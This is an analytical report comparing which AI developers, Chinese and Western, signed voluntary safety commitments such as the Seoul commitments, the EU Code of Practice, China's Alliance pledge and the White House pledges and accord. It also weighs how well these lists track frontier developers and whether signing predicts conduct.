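Three of the 20 companies on the Seoul list are Chinese: Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. No Chinese company is on the EU Code's list. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, signed neither, but most of them signed a similar pledge in China in December 2024. A count based only on the international lists would miss most of the country's leading developers.

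### The three that signed at Seoul

Zhipu signed at the summit in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined the following February. All three are start-ups backed by larger companies. Zhipu's backers include Tencent, the Alibaba group and the phone maker Xiaomi, according to MLex.

Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI each promised a framework in the Seoul commitments, but none seems to have published one. METR listed all three as missing in 2025. In October of that year, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found no published framework from Zhipu. It didn't grade MiniMax or 01.AI, and the latest check on those two dates from around the start of 2026. 01.AI has since pulled back from training large models, so a framework may have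 little to cover.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a comparison sheet from November, lists Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress. METR found no such framework a month later, and the Institute's own July 2026 report also contradicts the sheet. Some entries on the sheet rely on companies' survey answers, so Zhipu may have been describing an internal document.

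A count of safety frameworks would include none of the three Chinese signatories at Seoul, compared with 12 of the other 17 (71%).

Signing hasn't visibly set Zhipu apart from its Chinese competitors either. In July 2026 the Institute's reviewers gave it an overall score of 0.88 out of 4.3. Alibaba, which never signed, got 0.87, and both received a D- for their safety frameworks. The reviewers thought these ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation, not initiative by the companies. However, Zhipu answered the Institute's survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

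### Leading developers that never signed

Several other Chinese companies have a strong claim to be at or near the frontier. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the risks Chinese AI poses to American national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with very capable systems for coding, reasoning and carrying out tasks. In an article on the *International AI Safety Report*, China Daily said models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had narrowed the gap with the leading closed models, in some cases to less than a year. ByteDance and Huawei are on Epoch AI's compute-based list, and Xiaomi trains its own large models.

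None of these seven companies has ever been on the Seoul list. The table compares them with the three that have.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Chinese pledge of December 2024 | Evidence of a model at or above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | May 2024 | Yes | Epoch AI estimate, 3.6 x 10^25 |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | Yes | Possible, for a video model |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | Yes | None known |
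| Alibaba | Never | Yes | Speculative estimate, 1.5 x 10^25 |
| ByteDance | Never | Yes, through a subsidiary | Epoch AI estimate, 2.5 x 10^25 |
| Huawei | Never | Yes | Borderline estimate, 1.1 x 10^25 |
| DeepSeek | Never | Yes | V3 and R1 were well below |
| Tencent | Never | Yes | None known |
| Moonshot | Never | No | Uncertain, for Kimi K3 |
| Xiaomi | Never | No | None known |

Four of the seven (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Xiaomi) aren't among the 36 companies on the lists compared in the previous section. DeepSeek is the clearest omission. It signed neither international text, its best-known models used too little compute for Epoch AI's list, and its revenue is probably too small for California's law. Of all these lists, only the Chinese pledge includes it.

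### The Alliance's commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. The AI Industry Alliance organised the commitments. This industry body has close ties to CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is a think tank of the Chinese industry ministry.

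The 17 companies fall into four rough groups:

- large technology companies: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent
- start-ups that build language models: 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu
- older AI and software companies: 360, Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
- telephone operators: China Mobile and China Telecom

Some Chinese developers are hard to recognise in the English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which gives registered company names, some in literal translation. MiniMax appears as Shanghai Xiyu, DeepSeek as DeepQuest and 01.AI as Zero One Everything. ByteDance appears only through Volcano Engine, its cloud-computing subsidiary. Someone who searched the text for "DeepSeek" or "ByteDance" would find nothing and might conclude that neither had signed.

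Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text, because some of the language is identical. Both documents include red-teaming, openness about what models can do, and research on risks. They differ most on what a company must do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

| Subject | Seoul | Alliance |
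|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models | AI models in general |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| If a model is too risky | Don't develop or deploy it | No promise to stop |
| Publication | A safety framework by the Paris summit | Safety measures, and each model's capabilities and limitations |
| Testing | Before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training | Before release or update, including reliability in fields such as healthcare and finance |
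| Open models | No specific promise | Appropriate safety measures for open-source releases |

A baseline could work like a threshold, but the Alliance's text doesn't connect it to any decision about releasing a model, so a company could miss its baseline and release the model anyway without breaking its commitment. But the Chinese signatories made more detailed promises about everyday security, such as encrypting customers' data, checking training data for tampering and testing their own systems against intruders.

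The Alliance's list is also a poor count of frontier developers because the Alliance's text applies equally to a company with a face-recognition product and to one training a trillion-parameter language model. The Seoul commitments do define frontier AI, although nobody checks whether a signatory has any such AI.

CAICT followed up by asking signatories to send details of how they were carrying out the commitments by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for testing. Concordia AI reports that CAICT pointed to the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic and encouraged companies to share their own methods for evaluating risk. CAICT, a state think tank, asked only that companies send it this information, so a company could have complied fully without publishing anything.

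### Later versions and a dispute about DeepSeek

In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several partners released a revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. The partners belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that represents China in meetings with other countries' AI safety institutes. The revised framework adds promises on preventing frontier risks and on international cooperation, according to Secrss (2025), a Chinese security website that reproduced the document in full.

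The new wording on frontier risks is mostly about misuse. It asks companies to study how people could abuse AI systems and to prevent abuse in high-risk settings. The 2024 text also asked them to assess "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, but the 2025 version omits that phrase. The revision is therefore stronger on misuse but arguably weaker on loss of control.

Elmgren and colleagues describe the revision as a second round of commitments and note that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from it. A commenter below their article disputes this, calling the revised text a work plan that companies hadn't yet signed and adding that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments. The revised text supports the commenter's account on one point: it names no companies, so the absence of DeepSeek's name is weak evidence that it withdrew. Its introduction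 attributes the text to members of the Association, and CAICT said it would go on working with the companies that had signed. The claim about DeepSeek's disclosure rests on an anonymous comment and a link to CAICT's website.

No company seems to have joined the original 17 signatories since, and China Daily still gave that number in February 2026. That month, 13 Chinese companies signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, which doesn't name them. Adding the two numbers would probably count the same companies twice.

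The Alliance's list is loose, but it fills most of the gaps in Seoul's. Three companies are on both lists, which together contain 34 companies. These include 12 of the 13 developers (92%) on the compute-based list with Alibaba added, compared with nine (69%) for Seoul alone. Only Aramco is missing. However, the share of listed companies with a large enough model falls from 45% to 35%. For a quick list of candidates to check one by one, the two pledges together are better than either alone.

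### Chinese safety frameworks

China's published frameworks for managing severe AI risks come from a state-backed laboratory and a standards committee, not from the companies that build the leading models.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2025, is the closest match to what the Seoul signatories promised. It describes a process for monitoring and managing the risks of frontier models. Elmgren and colleagues report that the two organisations also published an analysis of Chinese and foreign models based on the framework, and that the laboratory used testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute. Shanghai AI Lab signed neither the Seoul text nor the Alliance's. No Chinese company is known to have adopted the framework as its own.

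The other main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The committee published the first version in September 2024 and the second a year later. Judging by the headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a third followed in September 2026. In the second version, the committee warns that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the proposed countermeasure unsatisfying because it amounts to a sentence about strengthening the assessment of security flaws.

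This framework is national guidance, so it has no list of adopters to count. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped write a TC260 guideline for organisations that develop or use AI, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). The guideline is a reference text based on principles such as transparency and reasonable risk control. Helping to draft it shows that a company takes part in Chinese standard-setting, but doesn't commit the company to any limit on its own models.

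There are also signs of safety work inside the companies that a count of published frameworks would miss. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with a two-layer approach involving its Qwen model team and its security department. Concordia AI's autumn headlines mention a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance.

CAICT has historically published the results of its independent safety benchmark without naming the developers, so outsiders can't use them to see whose models were tested. In February 2026 it expanded the benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, but the tests it planned for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks.

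### The register of generative AI services

Since July 2023, China has also required developers to register with the government any chatbot or image generator that is open to the public there. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, in its review of 2024, describes the process as similar to licensing, with tests for prohibited content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. The register had 302 entries by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year.

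The total must be larger now. If it kept growing by about 20 a month, as it did in 2024, it would have passed 700 by the autumn of 2026.

A rule determines which services are on China's list of registered generative AI services, as with the developers covered by the EU threshold or SB 53, but in China the authorities announce the registrations. The list is of little use for counting frontier developers because the rule depends on who can use a service, not on the model's capability or training compute. In July 2026, for example, the internet regulator announced that seven generative AI services that run on phones had completed registration, according to a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. None is likely to involve a frontier model.

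A count of registered services also counts some companies more than once. For example, a company that registers a chatbot, an image generator and a writing assistant, all built on the same model, has three entries for one model. Like the EU threshold, the register misses models that a company keeps for its own research.

According to the same digest, the regulator dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that had broken the rules in the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI. Epoch AI's data, by comparison, includes four Chinese developers with a model estimated at or above 10^25 FLOP.

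The register could still help find developers that other methods miss. Companies with a public chatbot in China should be on it because the law requires them to register, even if they publish nothing about their models and do badly on leaderboards. Using it would take a lot of work, since a researcher would have to group several hundred services by owner, remove those built on someone else's model, and then look for evidence of large training runs among the rest.

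### Why so few Chinese companies signed abroad

None of the companies that stayed away has publicly explained its decision in the available sources, so the four common explanations all involve some inference.

Some Chinese developers may be missing from the Seoul commitments because they weren't invited. Singer reports that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit because they realised how much the absence of Chinese firms would matter, but he doesn't name the companies or his source. If he is right, a lack of invitations can't explain every absence. DeepSeek was little known outside the industry in May 2024, and officials may not have thought of it. They could hardly have overlooked it by February 2025, when two other Chinese companies joined, but whether anyone asked it to sign then is unknown.

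Not selling in Europe could explain a Chinese developer's absence from the EU Code, but not from the Seoul commitments, which aren't tied to any particular market. It is a weak explanation even for the Code, because the Commission has sent binding information requests to several Chinese companies, which suggests that it considers them providers of general-purpose models in the EU. Some companies may have a model on the European market that is too small for the Code's safety chapter to be relevant, but plenty of small European companies signed anyway.

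Chinese developers already have duties at home. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of meetings around the Shanghai conference, found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers likewise criticised Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek for deferring to government guidance. A company with that attitude might see little point in a foreign pledge that no Chinese regulator will check.

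Domestic duties and the Seoul commitments cover different things. According to the Asia Society, Chinese regulators focus on keeping AI output within the state's content rules and much less on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Complying with them would therefore do little to meet the Seoul commitments. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also had the same domestic duties as other Chinese developers and signed anyway. Domestic regulation may well make companies less interested in foreign pledges, but it doesn't explain why these three signed and DeepSeek and Moonshot did not.

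**Politics made it unattractive.** Singer suggests that China often prepares to join an international effort by launching its own version first. In 2023 it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. On this view, the Alliance's pledge gave companies a ministry-backed Chinese text to sign and might have led them to sign Seoul's. The dates partly fit, since MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Alliance's text in December 2024 and Seoul's about six weeks later, but none of the other 14 followed.

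Singer also suggests that the Chinese text has no red lines because the government wanted to encourage AI to help the economy, after a crackdown on technology companies had shaken confidence. This is his interpretation, but it is plausible and would explain why large companies with close ties to the state preferred the milder text.

Relations with the United States probably matter too. American officials have accused leading Chinese AI companies of military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu deny. In March 2025 the US added the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, to its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed organisations. People the Asia Society spoke to in 2026 named these listings and export controls as their main grievance. A Chinese company might reasonably doubt that signing a Western-led pledge would bring it better treatment.

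There was clearly no general political ban on Chinese companies signing safety pledges, though politics may have discouraged some, especially the largest. The Chinese government signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the final statement of the Paris summit in 2025, which the US and UK declined to sign. Three Chinese companies joined the Seoul list with no reported consequences at home.

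## Who chooses to sign, and why?

Signatory lists match the compute-based count poorly, partly because companies choose whether to sign. A company appears on a list only if it was able to sign, wanted to, and remained a signatory. The table shows which companies drop out and which get in at each step.

| Step | Developers it removes | Companies it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| Being able to sign | Seoul: companies that officials may not have approached. EU Code: companies with no plans for the EU market | EU Code: any provider of a general-purpose model, and companies that only plan to build one |
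| Wanting to sign | Companies that dislike the text, such as Meta | Small companies that risk little by signing and gain publicity |
| Staying signed | EU Code: eight small companies so far | Seoul: companies that have since stopped training large models |

### Being able to sign

*AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a European Commission notice from 17 July, invites any provider of a general-purpose model to sign the EU Code. A separate Commission question-and-answer page describes the invitation a little more narrowly, as going to providers with "existing or planned operations in the EU market". Aramco, whose model may never have been on sale in Europe, would have had little reason to sign.

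Governments had more control over who joined the summit pledges, but the UK and South Korea never published a list of the companies they approached before Seoul. A company's absence therefore means little on its own. ByteDance's absence, for example, could reflect its own refusal or only the officials' choice of whom to invite.

The wording of a pledge can also determine who is able to make it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) describes how the White House changed its pledges during 2023. In July, they covered models more powerful than the industry's best, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September, when eight more companies joined, they covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company far behind the leaders could then make a promise that would apply to its next model.

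### What companies gain by signing

The EU Code offers signatories the clearest benefits because it is tied to the AI Act, which carries fines. For signatories, the European Commission mainly checks whether they follow the Code. Companies that don't sign must report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. The Commission warns that these companies may also get more requests for information and model access, because officials will know less about how they comply.

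The AI Office also gave signatories a grace period until 2 August 2026, promising to treat those that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi reported that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines. At the maximum rate of 3%, a company with a turnover of €100 billion would be fined €3 billion, so a 10% reduction would save it €300 million.

Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, quotes an objection from the European policy manager of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, who said that the Code went beyond the Act and would leave signatories with a heavier regulatory burden. The Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations.

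The companies that signed gave fairly practical reasons. OpenAI saw the Code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in an interview quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that his company would probably sign and that it welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry.

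Others signed despite serious reservations, so a signature doesn't show that a company agrees with the Code. Kroet reported that Google's head of global affairs said the Act and the Code risked slowing down AI in Europe, and Mistral had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a company could say no, although doing so brought the prospect of extra scrutiny.

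Membership of the Signatory Taskforce is another benefit of signing. It came too late to explain the first signatures, but it is a better explanation for why companies stay. The AI Office announced the Taskforce on 2 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, six months after the first 26 companies signed.

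It is unclear whether signatories have faced lighter scrutiny in practice. According to Mondaq, the AI Office didn't send its August 2026 copyright requests to companies that had joined its informal talks, which suggests that cooperation spares a company some formal questions. But OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, received repeated questions about their safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission would probably have questioned any company about such incidents, signatory or not.

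The Seoul and White House pledges offered no such legal benefits, so the likely attractions are publicity, a place at the summit and how little the promise required. Companies rarely give reasons like these in public, so the evidence is indirect. Four companies joined the Seoul list on the last Friday before the Paris summit, which would make sense if they wanted to arrive as signatories. Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary measures carry no penalties and often have no monitoring. A company can therefore appear to take significant action without changing anything.

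### Meta and xAI

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He argued that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers, that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act, and that it would throttle the development and use of AI models in Europe. In a longer extract on TipRanks, he also cited wider opposition, including a letter in which 44 large European businesses, among them Airbus, Siemens and SAP, had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock".

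The Commission promoted the Code as a source of legal certainty, but the complaint about legal uncertainty could also be valid. Signing gives a clear standard to a company that already does most of what the Code describes, while a company that objects to some of the measures would be binding itself to a text that the AI Office will interpret. According to Andrews, signatories of the safety chapter also accept that it needs a "purposive interpretation", meaning a reading according to its aims. A lawyer could reasonably worry about what that would come to include.

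Kaplan's claim that the Code went too far is harder to assess, since some lawmakers complained of the opposite. Members of the European Parliament, including one who had led its negotiations on the Act, argued that the final draft narrowed the Act's scope and created legal uncertainty.

Meta may have had an unstated commercial reason for not signing. Llama 3.1 405B doesn't have to comply until August 2027, so the first-year grace period was less useful to Meta than to a company about to launch a new model.

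Meta is willing to sign AI pledges. It signed the White House pledges in 2023, the Seoul commitments in 2024, and, in September 2026, the accord covered in Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). It also signed the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content, which is connected to duties under the AI Act, so it doesn't seem to sign only when no regulator will use the text against it. In *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, De Biase (2026) took the labelling signature as a change of heart by a company that had opposed European standards on ideological grounds. A simpler explanation is that Meta judged each text on its terms and found the labelling code easier to accept.

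xAI took a middle course two weeks after Meta's announcement. It supported the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an over-reach, and it said that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It didn't specify which measures it meant. Under the copyright chapter, signatories promise not to get around paywalls when they collect training data, and to keep their web crawlers away from sites known for piracy. Any of this could be costly for a company that trains on large amounts of text from the web.

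Reporters asked Meta, Google and Microsoft whether they would sign, but nobody reported on the hundreds of smaller companies that could have signed and didn't. This makes it impossible to tell what share of eligible companies refused, or whether Meta's reasons are typical.

### Small companies without a frontier model

Signing is much less of a burden for a small company than for Google, because the demanding safety chapter has little practical effect on the small company. A company that hasn't built a model yet has nothing to document or test, so signing commits it to very little until it builds one.

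The benefits, however, may be greater for a small company. A start-up without a compliance department can fill in the Code's standard documentation form, which is easier than designing its own method and defending it to the AI Office. The Commission says signatories also gain trust from "other stakeholders", which a little-known start-up needs more than Microsoft does. Being on the same official list as OpenAI could help it win customers or investors. None of the small signatories seems to have explained its decision publicly, so these motives are inferences from the terms of the Code.

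The same thing happened with the White House pledges, one of which was to develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated audio and images. Wang and colleagues gave 14 of the 16 signatories full marks on this pledge, but eight of those 14 got them because they don't make audio or image models and so had nothing to label.

The burden of signing rises with the size of a company's models, while the publicity is worth most to little-known companies. This would produce over-coverage even if every signatory were sincere.

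### Staying signed

The eight companies that disappeared from the EU list were all small. All seven developers of very large models, counting xAI, stayed on the list, compared with 12 of the 20 other original signatories (60%).

That pattern could be partly luck. If eight of the 27 companies had left at random, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the seven large developers was among them. Still, the result makes sense, because large developers needed a way to show compliance once fines became possible in August 2026.

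No company has left the Seoul list, not even 01.AI, which has pulled back from large models, so the list shows who was willing to sign in 2024 and early 2025.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Statisticians have a method for estimating the size of a population from two incomplete lists, called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to count fish. Suppose a biologist nets 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later she nets 60, and 20 of them have marks. Marked fish make up a third of the second catch, so her first catch was probably about a third of all the fish in the lake. The formula is:

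total ≈ first catch x second catch / fish in both

100 x 60 / 20 = 300 fish

It is tempting to treat the Seoul commitments and the EU Code as two catches of frontier developers. The compute-based list of 12 makes it possible to test this, because the total is known. Nine of the 12 signed at Seoul, five signed the Code, and all five Code signatories had also signed at Seoul:

9 x 5 / 5 = 9 developers

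The estimate is three too low. Every Code signatory in the group was already on the Seoul list, so the formula implies that the list is complete. But Aramco, ByteDance and Huawei are also in the group, and they signed neither text.

The method assumes that being in the first catch doesn't affect the chance of being in the second. If that were true here, about 3.75 of the 12 developers would have signed both texts, and the formula would give the right answer. But five of the nine Seoul signatories signed the Code, and none of the other three developers did. Companies that sign one text tend to sign the other, probably because the same features make both attractive, such as European customers and a policy team that deals with Western governments.

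With numbers this small, the pattern could also have arisen by chance. If five of the 12 had signed the Code at random, there would be a 16% chance that all five were Seoul signatories. The estimate is also very sensitive to how many companies are on both lists. It would have been about 11 with four and 15 with three. A standard correction for small samples, which adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, gives 9 again.

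The error goes the other way if the two lists attract different kinds of company. Three of the 12 developers made the Chinese pledge of December 2024: ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu. Only Zhipu also signed at Seoul:

9 x 3 / 1 = 27 developers

That is more than twice the true number. Chinese companies mostly signed the Chinese text and Western companies the Seoul one, so the overlap is small, which inflates the estimate.

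These calculations work only because Epoch AI's estimates had already identified the 12 developers. A researcher without those estimates might use the full lists, which have 20 and 22 names with nine in common, and the formula would give about 49 companies. That might be a rough guess at how many companies are inclined to sign AI pledges, but it would be a very poor estimate of how many are at the frontier.

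### Does signing predict conduct?

A signatory list would still be useful if signing showed that a company behaves more responsibly. The most detailed evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House pledges. They divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators using the pledges' own words, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company got a point for each indicator it had met, according to its own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

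The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed a year after the first companies. On two indicators, the evidence fell far short of the promises. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had demonstrably shared non-public information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

Protecting model weights from theft was the weakest area. The paper gives an average of 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The figures differ only because Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets zero in the paper's list of the worst performers and full marks in its table of scores. The overall averages fit the higher figure.

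Earlier signatories did better, and so did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers:

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Non-members | 10 | 40.7% |

These results largely overlap because the first seven signatories were the Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) plus Inflection. Inflection scored only 36.7%, like many of the companies that signed later, so being a large developer with a policy staff looks more important than signing early. Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that the pledges better fit the first group's business practices, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence.

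The scores measure what companies disclosed, not necessarily what they did. Only one of the eight pledges was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the others in private and scored zero on them. Large companies also publish more. But every signatory got a point for joining a forum to share safety information, because all of them belonged to the same government consortium.

The study's main weakness for judging the effect of signing is that it has no comparison group. The same 30 indicators could be applied to xAI and Mistral, which weren't among the 16. Without that comparison, a score of 53% could mean that the pledges changed a great deal or nothing. An earlier review by Melissa Heikkilä for *MIT Technology Review*, which Wang and colleagues summarise, also had no comparison group. She asked the first seven signatories what they had done in the first year, and six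 replied. She found progress on testing models and watermarking, but less on sharing information and public reporting.

Epoch AI's list allows a rough comparison of signatories and non-signatories. Of the five developers on it that signed the EU Code, four (80%) had published a safety framework by METR's count, compared with two of the seven that didn't sign (29%), Meta and NVIDIA. This difference predates the Code, so it isn't evidence that signing makes companies publish. All six frameworks existed, at least in draft, by March 2025, four months before the Code was finished.

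The Seoul commitments are a slightly better test, because some companies published safety frameworks afterwards. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had frameworks by the time of the summit. Of the other six signatories on Epoch AI's list, three published one, compared with none of the three non-signatories. The numbers are too small to show how much of that difference came from signing.

Better evidence may have to come from regulators. Uuk describes an open letter from November 2026 in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much compute a company used and how its models performed in tests.

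## How have the lists changed since 2023?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the only companies that have signed all five of the main voluntary texts on advanced AI outside China: the White House pledges of 2023, the Seoul commitments, the EU Code, a set of commitments from a 2026 summit in New Delhi, and a White House accord from September 2026. Counting only the Code's current signatories, 43 companies have signed at least one. The names changed mostly because the texts had different organisers and asked for different things. Only a few changes came from companies starting or stopping work on very large models.

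### The White House pledges

In May 2023 the White House met the chief executives of four American companies it considered at the forefront of AI: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By July its list also included Amazon, Inflection and Meta, according to its fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. A second fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), names the eight that joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

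The second group had far fewer frontier developers than the first. Five of the first seven companies are on Epoch AI's list of developers with a model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, while NVIDIA is the only one from the second group. Adobe and Stability AI were best known for image generators, Salesforce sold business software, and Scale AI prepared training data for other developers. The White House described both groups as "leading AI companies", so the number of companies with that label more than doubled in two months.

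The 71% figure also comes from comparing a 2023 list with 2025 estimates. In July 2023 GPT-4 was probably the only released model above 10^25 FLOP, so only one of the seven companies would have qualified at the time. The White House seems to have picked companies it expected to reach that scale soon, which was a good guess.

### The New Delhi commitments

On 19 February 2026, at the fourth international AI summit in New Delhi, the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, describes them as bringing together leading frontier companies and India's own innovators.

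The fullest list of names seems to come from a consultancy, The Asia Group, rather than the Indian government. Its *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with four Indian developers: BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. That makes 11 companies, with Anthropic listed twice. The names are introduced with "including", so there may be others.

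The companies promised to publish anonymised usage data from their AI systems by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and to improve how they test models in different languages and cultures. Neither promise involves dangerous capabilities, and TIME noted that the text made no overt mention of the coordination that earlier summits had attempted. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that delegates in the corridors had discussed risks such as loss of control, but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome".

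A company can keep both promises with a fairly small model. Sarvam, for example, announced a model with 105 billion parameters at the summit. Even if the model used all of them on every token, reaching the EU threshold would have taken:

10^25 / (6 x 1.05 x 10^11) ≈ 1.6 x 10^13 tokens

Sarvam is unlikely to be above the threshold. Reaching it would take 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and a mixture-of-experts model would need several times as many. Four of the 11 signatories (36%) are on the compute-based list, or six (55%) if Amazon and Microsoft have also crossed the threshold.

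Nolan reports that 88 countries and international organisations adopted the New Delhi Declaration at the same summit, while The Asia Group gives 89. The declaration is a separate document that no AI developer signed.

### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House released the document with their signatures, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, so the list is easy to confirm.

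Under the one-page accord, companies that develop and deploy frontier models are supposed to have four layers of oversight: internal controls on what their models can do, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord is not legally enforceable, although its text allows that governments might later turn it into law.

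The accord matches the other evidence better than any other voluntary list. All six signatories are on Epoch AI's compute-based list. Of the six developers on that list that didn't sign, five are based outside the United States and the other is Inflection. The accord matches California's law even more closely, since its signatories are the five companies that SB 53 most likely covers, plus NVIDIA. That is an overlap of five names out of six, or 83%, while the highest overlap between any two of the four lists compared earlier was 42%.

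Some of that may be luck, because many more executives attended the signing. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su and two Palantir executives among those who attended without signing, but doesn't explain why they didn't sign. Bezos no longer runs Amazon, so he may not have been there on its behalf, but Nadella could presumably have signed for Microsoft. If Microsoft and Amazon had signed, six of the eight companies would be on the compute list (75%) and the overlap with SB 53 would fall to 63%.

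### Who stayed on the lists

The table follows the 16 White House signatories through the four later texts. The EU column uses the list from September 2026. NVIDIA joined the Seoul list in February 2025.

| Company | Signed White House pledges | Seoul | EU Code | New Delhi | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
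| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inflection | July 2023 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cohere | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| IBM | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| NVIDIA | September 2023 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | No | No | No | No |
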